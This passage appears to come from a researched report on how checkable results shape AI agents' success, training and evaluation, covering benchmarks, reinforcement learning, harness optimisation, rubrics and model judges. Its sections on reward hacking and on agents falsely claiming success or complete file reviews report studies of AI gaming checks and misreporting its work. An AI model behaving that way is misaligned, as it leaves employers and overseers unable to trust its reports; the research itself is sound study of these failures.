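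Two of those tasks also gave the agent something to check against. Claude Code could have put the same parameters into its own page and the original and compared the graphs. Atlas had the real footnotes in the document it was copying. According to Dube, agents are highly effective when there is a target to reproduce, but these two had one and still went wrong. Claude Code either never compared the graphs or didn't act on the comparison. Atlas, working on the newsletter, had trouble with the website itself. A check helps only if the agent can carry it out and does, and an agent may be unable to make a comparison that is trivial for a person, or may not make it.

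OpenAI's figures from its own staff also seem to count against the idea that agents do better when results can be checked. People can run, test and time code for serving models, yet agents succeeded on only a quarter of the tasks involving it. They did much better at monitoring training runs, which seems to depend more on judgement. Serving code may simply be harder, since it has to work at large scale in a complicated existing system, and a full test may be slow or expensive. Monitoring may consist largely of watching for familiar warning signs. Unless the tasks are about equally difficult, comparing success rates can't show how much the checks help.

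Ho's forecasts suggest that checks matter in a different way, because a lack of them may slow progress even where agents currently do fairly well. He found writing an article easier than building the web page, and AI was better at writing than at publishing, but he expected AI to master writing last. He reasoned that companies can't easily keep improving AI's writing when nobody can measure whether it has improved. If so, checkability would be a better guide to how fast scores rise than to how high they are today.

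Money also complicates this prediction. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and roughly 350,000 writing jobs, with pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay makes total wages about nine times as large in software as in writing. AI developers therefore have a strong reason to work on coding apart from how easy it is to test, so faster progress in coding doesn't prove that tests are the cause.

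### Other reasons for failure

Many early failures on the Remote Labor Index were basic. Scale AI found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures, incomplete work in 35.7%, technical or file problems in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some projects had more than one of these problems. Agents handed in videos that stopped too soon, empty files, and houses whose design changed from one view to the next.

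A program can easily detect an empty file or a video of the wrong length. The agent's routine didn't catch such mistakes, but completion checks like those Wang and Huang built into their harness for small models would stop some of them. These failures support the view that checks matter, but they are a poor reason to expect a lasting limit on automation, because the checks already exist and take few resources to run. The 45.6% is harder to deal with, because a file can open perfectly and still contain work that Scale AI describes as amateurish or even "child-like".

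Other failures happen because agents are bad at using graphical software. When Epoch AI cited METR's time horizons in February, those for tasks that involve working from images of a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than the main ones. If they are 100 times shorter, an agent that could do five hours of ordinary software work would manage about three minutes of screen work. This fits Ho's difficulties with copying and pasting, and it would hurt an agent on any project that people normally do in a video editor or a 3D program.

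Agents have since become much better at using software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI reports that Astra also wins 98% of its runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a long strategy game it plays by clicking on the screen. If clumsy use of software had been the main obstacle, scores on work like Epoch AI's should have risen close to the full standard by the autumn, but GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria. Some of the tasks it failed, such as designing an experiment, need little skill with software.

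Missing context is a more serious rival explanation, because what looks like poor judgement may be ignorance of what the employer wants. Ho thought that too little information about his preferences as a writer, along with weak data analysis and graphing, held Opus 4.5 back more than its prose did. He also thought the missing information would be fairly easy to supply. In the October test, each model had about as much context as a new employee would get. For one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but did not work out from them what to leave out, and its chart had far too much on it. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple chart.

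That failure and GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment are better described as poor judgement, because in both cases the agent had what it needed and chose badly. In the November test, models also showed poor judgement in research tasks. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to pick out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

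Judgement and checking are hard to separate here. An agent that could tell a cluttered chart from a clear one would have revised its chart, so in a sense it lacked a check. But another tool or a longer run would not have supplied one. A person could have rejected the chart at a glance, so the employer had an easy check that the agent lacked. Better models might acquire that ability, as Amodei expects, or developers might find a substitute. This kind of work could then be automated even if nobody ever wrote a program to grade charts.

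Experiments that supply missing information are easier to interpret. If a short note about house style makes a rejected chart acceptable, the agent lacked context. If the note doesn't help but a reviewer's remark that the chart is cluttered does, the agent could do the work but had failed to see what was wrong. Ho's forty comments are a rough version of this test. In response, the agent fixed the missing graphs and links but left mistakes in the placement of text on graphs, which it apparently couldn't correct even when someone pointed them out.

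### Work that never reaches a benchmark

All of these tests are easier to grade than much of ordinary work. Ho compares this to searching under a streetlight, because developers want benchmarks they can run quickly and often, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. Models then reach the human level on the benchmark but still can't do much of the work around it. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, which widens the gap between a model's score and its ability to do the job.

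The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this because people are paid to inspect every deliverable. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge and found that it rated the newest models far too highly. But the need to grade the work still affected which projects were included. Scale AI started with 550 projects and removed those that were incomplete, hard to reproduce or below professional quality. It also excluded types of work that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or that take a long time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

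A project is also easier to grade when a professional has already completed it. A grader can compare the agent's floor plan with the professional's and judge which better fits the brief, but an employer who commissions a new floor plan has only the agent's version and may not notice a misplaced wall.

This selection also weakens the comparison between checkable and uncheckable work. If benchmark builders drop the jobs that nobody can grade, as Salapa did with one of his, the remaining jobs differ less in how easy they are to check. Other differences, such as the software an agent has to use, will then seem to matter more. The weak link between checkability and success in the published results may therefore understate how much checks matter across a whole job.

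## How checkable results are used to improve models and harnesses

Ho expected AI to master article writing last of his three tasks, because developers can't easily keep improving something they can't measure. Jason Wei makes a more general claim in his *verifier's law*, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

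### Five conditions, applied to three tasks

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality (low noise), and a graded score can rank several solutions to the same problem. The table applies these conditions to three office tasks.

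| Condition | Fixing a bug | Preparing a tax return | Writing a strategy memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Yes, once someone has described the correct behaviour | Mostly, though advisers dispute some items | No, and executives may disagree for good reasons |
| Speed | Seconds or minutes, with tests | Seconds with a correct return to compare against, otherwise hours | Months or years |
| Scale | Thousands of checks at once | The same with reference returns, but specialists are scarce | A firm can follow only one strategy at a time |
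| Low noise | Good if the tests are thorough | Good for arithmetic, worse for classification | Poor, because luck and competitors also affect profits |
| Graded score | Share of tests passed | Number of wrong lines, or the size of the error in tax | Readers can rank memos, but may be ranking the prose |

The bug fix is the easiest to check because a programmer can write the tests in advance. Wei notes that this kind of preparation can make checking much easier. An answer key does the same for a maths problem, and the filed returns did it for Salapa's tax case. The memo is more like a novel diet, another of Wei's examples, which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

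Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he points out that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare against. No one has measured verifiability on a scale that would give "proportional" a precise meaning, either.

Karpathy reached a similar rule in *Verifiability* (November 2025). In the 1980s, he writes, the best guide to which jobs computers would change was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers of neural networks instead specify a goal and let training find the program, so the best guide now is whether the result is verifiable. He thinks of this as whether AI can practise the task, which requires that the agent can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for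 each. Wei's list doesn't include starting again, which matters in office work because an agent can't reopen a negotiation it has spoiled the way it can restore the original code after a failed repair.

Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, later added that AI companies also have to care about the task. The summary, which a model wrote from his talk and he read before posting, multiplies four factors: verifiability, attention in training, coverage in the data, and economic value. The formula is not usable for calculation, but it implies that progress on a perfectly checkable task can lag if developers ignore it. His example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He thinks this is because OpenAI added a lot of chess data. He also said that almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, if a panel of model judges grades it.

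### Training the model

Developers can hill-climb on a model's weights, on the harness around it, or on a single answer. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. In a common version, *group relative policy optimization*, the model attempts the same task several times and the training procedure scores each attempt against the others:

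advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times, and two attempts pass the tests. A pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the text and tool calls in the passing attempts more likely, and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Every step in an attempt gets the same number, so a sensible step in a failed attempt also becomes less likely. Over thousands of groups of attempts, such mistakes should partly cancel out.

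If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This makes very hard tasks inefficient to train on. An agent that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will produce no successes in 92% of groups of eight. A graded score helps because it still separates nearly correct attempts from hopeless ones.

The full objective often includes a penalty for changing the model too much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to maximising the average of

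verify(y, y\*) − β × KL.

Here verify(y, y\*) is the verifier's score for the model's answer y, given the correct answer y\*. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

This kind of training needs a great many checks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a model with four billion parameters on 5,000 maths problems. Each run generated and scored about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours. A specialist spending ten minutes on each answer would need about five working years to check one run.

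### Rewriting the harness

In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a second model, the optimiser, rewrite the harness without changing the first model's weights. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which asks questions about a fixed collection of documents, and tasks from WebArena-Verified on shopping, Reddit and map websites. They divided the tasks from each benchmark into 200 training tasks, 50 "gate" tasks for deciding whether to keep a change, and 50 final tasks not used in the optimisation.

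The starting harness could call the model and its tools but contained no strategy. It ran training tasks until it had collected a handful of failures, recording which functions had run in each. The optimiser then changed or added up to ten functions, trying to fix several failures at once, and the new harness reran the failed tasks. After a set number of repairs, the harness also ran the gate tasks. If its success rate on them was lower than the last accepted version's, the system restored that version.

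Li and colleagues developed each harness with one model and then tested it with three. The table compares each harness's success rate on the final tasks with that of a plain loop in which the model chose every action.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain loop | Grown harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-20b | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% | 29.3% |
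| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% | 44.7% |
| WebArena-Verified | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% |

The grown harness's scores have a margin of error of 12 to 13 points, so the gain in the top row could be luck. The two smaller models' gains on the websites are much too large to be luck. The grown harness also made 76% to 92% fewer calls to the model, because ordinary code had taken over the routine decisions. This smaller role for the model would explain why all three models did about equally well on the websites.

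But the final tasks came from the same three kinds of website as the training tasks, and the harness had acquired separate routines for each kind. The experiment therefore shows that automatic optimisation can work for repeated tasks of a familiar kind, but not that the harness would help on an unfamiliar site.

The gate improved results in shorter trials on BrowseComp-Plus. When Li and colleagues removed it, success on the gate tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16%, as repairs for new failures broke what had worked before. That version solved 22% of the final tasks, compared with 36% for the full method. Each trial was run only once, and the difference is seven tasks out of 50, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

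### Searching for one answer

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, uses a language model to search for the best solution to a single problem. The model proposes candidates, a program scores them, and the best ones become starting points for further proposals. Wei calls this a clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one.

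Developers in ordinary machine learning worry about *overfitting*, or tuning a system so closely to its training cases that it does badly on new ones. That isn't a concern here because there are no new cases. A better packing of hexagons is a real result even if the method that found it is useless for anything else. Wei sums this up as "train=test".

Programmers can use the same approach on a single program. Willison (2026) points out that an agent can act on the goal "make it faster" once it has a script that times the program. ByteDance Seed's agent did something similar when it submitted 224 versions of its gravitational-wave analysis.

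### What goes wrong on real jobs

Many jobs don't produce enough repeated cases. Li and colleagues used 300 tasks for each benchmark, and a firm that does one reconciliation a month would take 25 years to collect that many. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gives the example of identifying macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. AI could probably learn to do this, but building a training pipeline for that laboratory, and then another for the next small task, would cost more than it was worth. He argues that a job involves a hundred such tasks a day, and that they change from one day to the next.

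Developers can pool similar work from many firms or simulate it, but this won't teach a model one firm's unwritten rules. Searching for an answer to a single case doesn't require similar cases, but someone has to score many attempts at it, and a consultant can't send a client 224 versions of a proposal to score.

Results also arrive late. If a pricing change takes six months to affect profits, a team can learn from only two changes a year, and the agent may be using a different model by the time each result arrives. By contrast, Yin and colleagues' training procedure collected 60 batches of scored answers in about three hours. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that it is generally impractical for developers to train on tasks that consume as many resources as real use does, though he thinks skills from tasks that use fewer resources might carry over fairly easily.

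Noisy grades do the most damage on tasks that a model can't yet do. Suppose every attempt is bad and the grader wrongly passes 10% of them. At least one attempt will then pass in 57% of groups of eight. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65, more than either correct repair got in the earlier example, because the formula gives the largest advantages to rare successes.

Graders' random mistakes push the model in different directions and tend to cancel out, but a consistent preference does not. If graders tend to favour long or confident memos, training will make the model's memos longer and more confident. When two partners in a firm disagree about what makes a good memo, the model may learn an average of their tastes that satisfies neither.

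Developers can also overfit to the tasks they use to decide which changes to keep. Suppose a harness has a 40% chance of success on every task, and a developer tries twenty rewordings of its instructions, none of which affects its success rate. On 50 tasks, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the best of the twenty will score about 53% on average. The developer would then adopt that wording and report a 13-point gain, although the harness's true success rate is still 40%.

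Li and colleagues guarded against this by keeping separate final tasks. An employer with only 50 past cases must choose between using them to improve the agent and saving them to test whether it has improved. The same problem arises when an agent searches for one answer and the score is only an estimate. For example, an agent that tests thousands of trading strategies on past prices will find some that did well by luck.

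### Raising the score without doing the work

*Reward hacking* means raising a check's score without doing the work the check was meant to measure. Suppose that two of an agent's eight attempts really fix the bug, and a third passes by changing the program only for the inputs in the tests. All three get the same advantage, +1.29, so training makes both the real fixes and the trick more likely. If the trick is easier to repeat, it may replace the real fixes. Once every attempt uses it, all the rewards are equal and provide no training signal to move the model away from it.

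*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes automatic verification as free of the errors of a learned reward model, and says it fails only when a wrong answer passes, for example because the tests are weak. Such failures can be large. In the 2026 FinBalance tests, feedback about mismatched totals made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse by 52 points at flagging contradictory documents, without any training. If training had also rewarded matching totals, a model that forced them to agree would have scored well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training with a fixed rubric on stories and health questions can likewise raise the score without improving the answers.

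Tests may also leave something out. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives the example of documentation, whose quality is hard for a program to grade. METR expected that training on automatic scores would make AI better at tasks a program can grade than at other tasks, which could lead people to overestimate how useful AI is in practice.

### Whether the skill spreads

These limits would matter much less if skill gained on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks, as Amodei says it does. Experiments with small models provide some evidence for this.

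Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths alone. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, from 45.7 to 53.2. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions lowered the average to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the version. The training method therefore affected whether learning maths helped with other tasks. But most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one test, and the model barely improved at following instructions (69.2 to 70.0). All four tests also have answers that a program can score.

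Yin and colleagues tested a model on open-ended conversation, which is closer to uncheckable work, and used another model as the judge. Training on maths with a simple answer checker raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on conversations with a reward model, which had learned to score answers from people's preferences, raised it to 61.2%. On Arena-Hard, maths training raised the win rate from 26.5% to 64.2%, and conversation training raised it to 79.4%. Maths training therefore gave 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard.

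Adding more checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored about the same on both tests as the one trained on maths. Longer answers don't fully explain the gap either, because the Arena-Hard scores were still 62.8% and 77.0% after a correction for length and formatting.

Skill also transferred in the other direction, from conversation to maths. Training on conversations raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as training on maths did (79.8%), although the reward model never saw a correct answer. This fits poorly with a strict reading of verifier's law, because an exact check added very little even in maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences. Their main model had not been trained as an assistant, so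 part of its improvement in conversation may have come from learning to answer requests properly.

The evidence on agents is more mixed. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at an invented computer-parts retailer. GLM 4.6 made 16 attempts at each task, and a model judge graded them using experts' rubrics. After training, GLM 4.6 completed 36.8% of new tasks at the same retailer, up from 25.4%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks of tool use and customer service, with the largest gain on another retail customer-service test. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which builds such training environments.

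Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found much less transfer. They trained two small models in one of five environments at a time, including a shopping site, a search task and a simulated household. The models gained 15 to 79 points in the environment they trained in, but their average change in the other four ranged from −3 to +7 points. The larger model's success rate on the shopping site rose from 29% to 47% after training on search, but fell to 10% after training in a simple grid world instead.

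Within one environment, skill carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones, and training on several environments together gave better overall results. Mehta and colleagues used a far larger model, and their tasks were more varied than a single game. Either difference could explain why their agent's skill carried over further. But all the tasks that Xi and colleagues used have automatic scores, and the outside benchmarks in the customer-support study were also built for scoring. These experiments therefore show how well skill carries over between checkable tasks, but give little evidence about contract review or strategy, where the agent would have to recognise good work without a check.

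### Why judgement may improve more slowly

Greenblatt wrote in April that AI's judgement was poor in many fields and was improving "substantially slower than general agentic capabilities". By judgement he means making sensible decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. In his own small research projects, he often compensated for agents' poor choices by having them do the project more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra low-value work.

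He suspects judgement comes mainly from *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and from reinforcement learning in the same field. He doesn't think judgement currently transfers well between fields. He estimates that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, so judgement would lag wherever developers can't train it directly. These are impressions from using the models, not measurements. He also thought pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026.

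Greenblatt was more positive about transfer later in the year, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. He said it looked "pretty good" in maths and expected it to be good, though not amazing, in AI research. He thought models were fairly good at all parts of research and exceptional at those with fast feedback. Patel objected that AI had proved specific results in maths but hadn't invented anything like group theory. Greenblatt replied that models were already producing small new ideas, and that founding a field was a much harder version of the same thing. He still thought models lacked the feel for detailed experiments that good researchers have.

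Karpathy attributes the lag to what developers reward. He finds that agents' code often works but is bloated and awkward, and he couldn't get a model to simplify a small program for training language models as much as he wanted. He thinks this is probably because training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to adding such a reward. If he is right, the difficulty is building a check for elegance that a model can't pass just by giving its code some superficial feature.

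Progress may also look slower than it is. As *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out, researchers who ask each new model to design an experiment and reject every design could conclude that nothing has changed, even if each design was closer to acceptable than the last.

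## What can stand in for a missing check

When there is no cheap, reliable check, developers and employers use weaker ones. They ask the agent whether it has finished, have another model review the work, test the part that a program can test, or pay an expert to comment. Bad work sometimes passes each of these checks, and researchers have measured how often this happens for several of them.

### The agent's own verdict

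An agent usually ends a task by reporting what it did, and accepting the report takes no work. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built a test that shows how far to trust such reports. The test, described in Shepard and Salimans's *AutomationBench* (2026), gives an agent one instruction to carry out across simulated email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases. A program then inspects the resulting data rather than the agent's report.

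Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which the agent must mark a sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The database contains three deals with similar names, the exchange-rate sheet has an outdated row, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email. A program checks six things, including that three other teams did not get the notice.

The best models in April 2026 completed fewer than 10% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. These are the false acceptance rates when the agents judge their own work. Opus completed 9.9% of tasks, so at most about 13% of its claims of success were true.

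The best scores now range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations, but Zapier's figures for false claims are still from April. As scores rise, an agent's claim of success is more likely to be true, even if the share of failures reported as successes stays the same. A model that completed 60% of tasks and claimed success in 80% of its failures would be right in about 65% of its claims of success.

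Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and checked the logs to see what each agent had read. In 68% of runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file, although all the files would have fit in its context. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

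Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Agents required to use sub-agents covered more files but were no more candid when their reviews were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

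An employer can easily catch this kind of false claim by having a program compare the report with the log. But the employer can't tell from the log whether the agent understood the files. In 18% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

False claims of success may also be rarer when someone else can see the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that customer-service agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks, 47% on retail tasks and 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. Telecom tasks may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the customer caused the lower rate.

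### A second agent as critic

The Center for AI Safety found that agents on the Remote Labor Index overrated their own work, so it added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center reports that the critic improved results but gives no figure.

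The critic seems to have approved a lot of work that people later rejected. Even Claude Fable 5, which did best, failed about 84% of its projects. The Center set the budgets to keep too many projects from reaching the limit, so the critic had presumably approved the work in many of the failed ones.

An extra look helps most with faults that anyone who opens the file would notice. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tried a prompt, which is simpler than a critic. It told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by turning its files into images and looking at them. The share of agents that looked at their files rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and the prompt eliminated them. Human graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. But 64% of its slide decks still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

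### Model judges

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human graders with a model judge, an agent that opened both the AI's work and the professional's and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's pass mark until its pass rate on four older agents matched the human graders' 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | People's pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Share of the judge's passes that people rejected |
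|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | At least 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | At least 56% |

The last column follows from the counts. People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's projects and the judge accepted 43, so people rejected at least 28 of the projects the judge accepted. The judge's false acceptance rate on GPT-5.5 was at least 12% (28 of the 225 projects that people rejected). On the older agents it can't have been much above 3%, because the judge accepted only about 3% of all their work. This fits Iyengar's finding that the same tests miss more of a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's.

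If those 28 projects were the only disagreements, the judge and the human graders agreed on 88% of GPT-5.5's projects. The judge's estimate of the automation rate was still nearly three times too high, because even a 12% false acceptance rate means accepting many bad projects when most of the work is bad.

The judge was much better at ranking models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means the same order. A developer could use such a judge to tell whether a new version has improved, but a ranking of models is not enough for a client who has to accept or reject one floor plan.

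The Center thinks the judge failed because grading these projects takes the same computer skills as doing them. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture didn't match its 3D model, for example, a judge has to find the 3D file, open it in the right program, look at it from several sides and compare it with the picture. Lean, by contrast, can check a proof without being able to produce it.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval has better reported results. It compares an AI's work with a professional's and picks the better one. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random picks would agree 50% of the time, so the grader's improvement over chance was about three-quarters of a second expert's. The experts disagreed often enough to suggest that many of these comparisons have no clear right answer.

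The averages leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues excluded because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. For example, it had no internet access and struggled with sounds other than speech. It also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and models often favour their own work. But it is far cheaper than experts, who took over an hour on average for each comparison.

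Judges that read only the record of a run can be misled by the agent's wording. Advani tried five models as judges with five prompts on the customer-service runs. The score was the chance that a judge would find a false claim of success more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would give 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Phrases such as "successfully updated" made judges more confident that the agent had finished, whether or not it had.

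A simple statistical program did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It had learned from earlier runs which words tend to accompany false claims. An employer could build something similar, but would first have to find out the true outcomes of a good number of past tasks.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one hard judgement with many easier ones. For *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Upwork had experienced freelancers write rubrics for 322 real jobs. Each rubric has 5 to 20 criteria, which the freelancers labelled critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5 and a justification, and a second clinician looked for missing criteria and badly chosen weights. Three models also graded the answers. When at least two of their grades on a criterion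 differed from the clinician's, the clinician reconsidered it and made the final decision.

Developers can use a rubric as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is usually the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric for summarising a contract gives 5 points for noticing that the other side can cancel at any time, and 1 point for each of ten routine details. A summary that misses the cancellation clause but includes every detail gets 10 points out of 15. One that includes the clause and four of the details gets 9. Training would favour the first summary, although a client would prefer the second.

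Rubrics do help in training when a group of attempts would otherwise all get the same reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups contained attempts with different scores. Combining the rubric with a search score raised this to 44%, and search results improved by up to 6%. But the method still needed an answer key, because the search score counted passages that contained the known answer to a public question.

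A higher rubric score doesn't necessarily mean better work. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. For each of 100 research goals, machine-learning experts, 25 in all, compared plans from before and after training. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. But they found the new plans less feasible (preferring them on this measure in only 36% of comparisons) and slightly less clear (44%). The experts judged only the written plans, so the study doesn't show whether the new plans would have led to better research.

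Studies of medical answers have found that this kind of training can do harm, although models did the judging. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics. The model's score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctors' separate criteria for whether an answer got the main decision right for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria. Two model judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, though both preferred the trained model in writing and conversation.

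The main problem was adding up the points, as in the contract example. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. A revised rubric grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group and avoided certain serious faults. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

The judge can also make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak judge and a strong one, and had three leading models recheck the results. Early in medical training with the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the model had newly learned to pass. By the end they rejected 65%, so the model was increasingly exploiting the judge's mistakes. A typical mistake was to pass a criterion that asked for two things when the answer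 contained only one.

With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, models that judged without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words and used a version of their model from before a stronger model stopped confirming the gains. These precautions may explain part of their better result, but they also studied a different subject, so it is hard to say how much the precautions mattered. Human experts haven't confirmed the medical results, and all the trained models in these studies were small, so there is still little evidence on whether rubric training improves work as judged by people.

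Experts may also find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to score one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written legal work that the researchers had produced at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers choosing between two versions picked the intended better one 67% of the time. When they scored versions with an expert-written rubric instead, the better one got the higher score only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

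The better versions were usually longer, and about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in direct comparisons was associated with length. This might be a bias, or it might be because careful legal work covers more. Even when direct comparison shows that one contract review is better than another, both could be unfit to send.

### Tests that cover part of the work

In August 2025, METR studied how much automatic tests can miss, using 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model now, passed the projects' hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without changes.

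Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. One had a fault in its main function that the projects' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, while the original tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average.

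The tests were useful, because most of the remaining work was tidying up. But four submissions passed, and none of them was ready to use. Poor documentation and formatting were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, so passing was little evidence of the qualities the tests did not cover. METR's sample was small, its own staff rather than the projects' maintainers reviewed the code, and both projects have unusually high standards.

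### Comments from an expert

Upwork tested whether agents could finish its jobs after an expert had commented on a failed attempt. Yi and colleagues restricted the benchmark to simple, clearly defined jobs at a fixed price. Freelancers marked the agents' work against the rubric and commented on each criterion. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion.

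People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* reports that one round of feedback raised completion from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Gemini and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5. The second attempt completed between 15% and 19% of the jobs that had failed.

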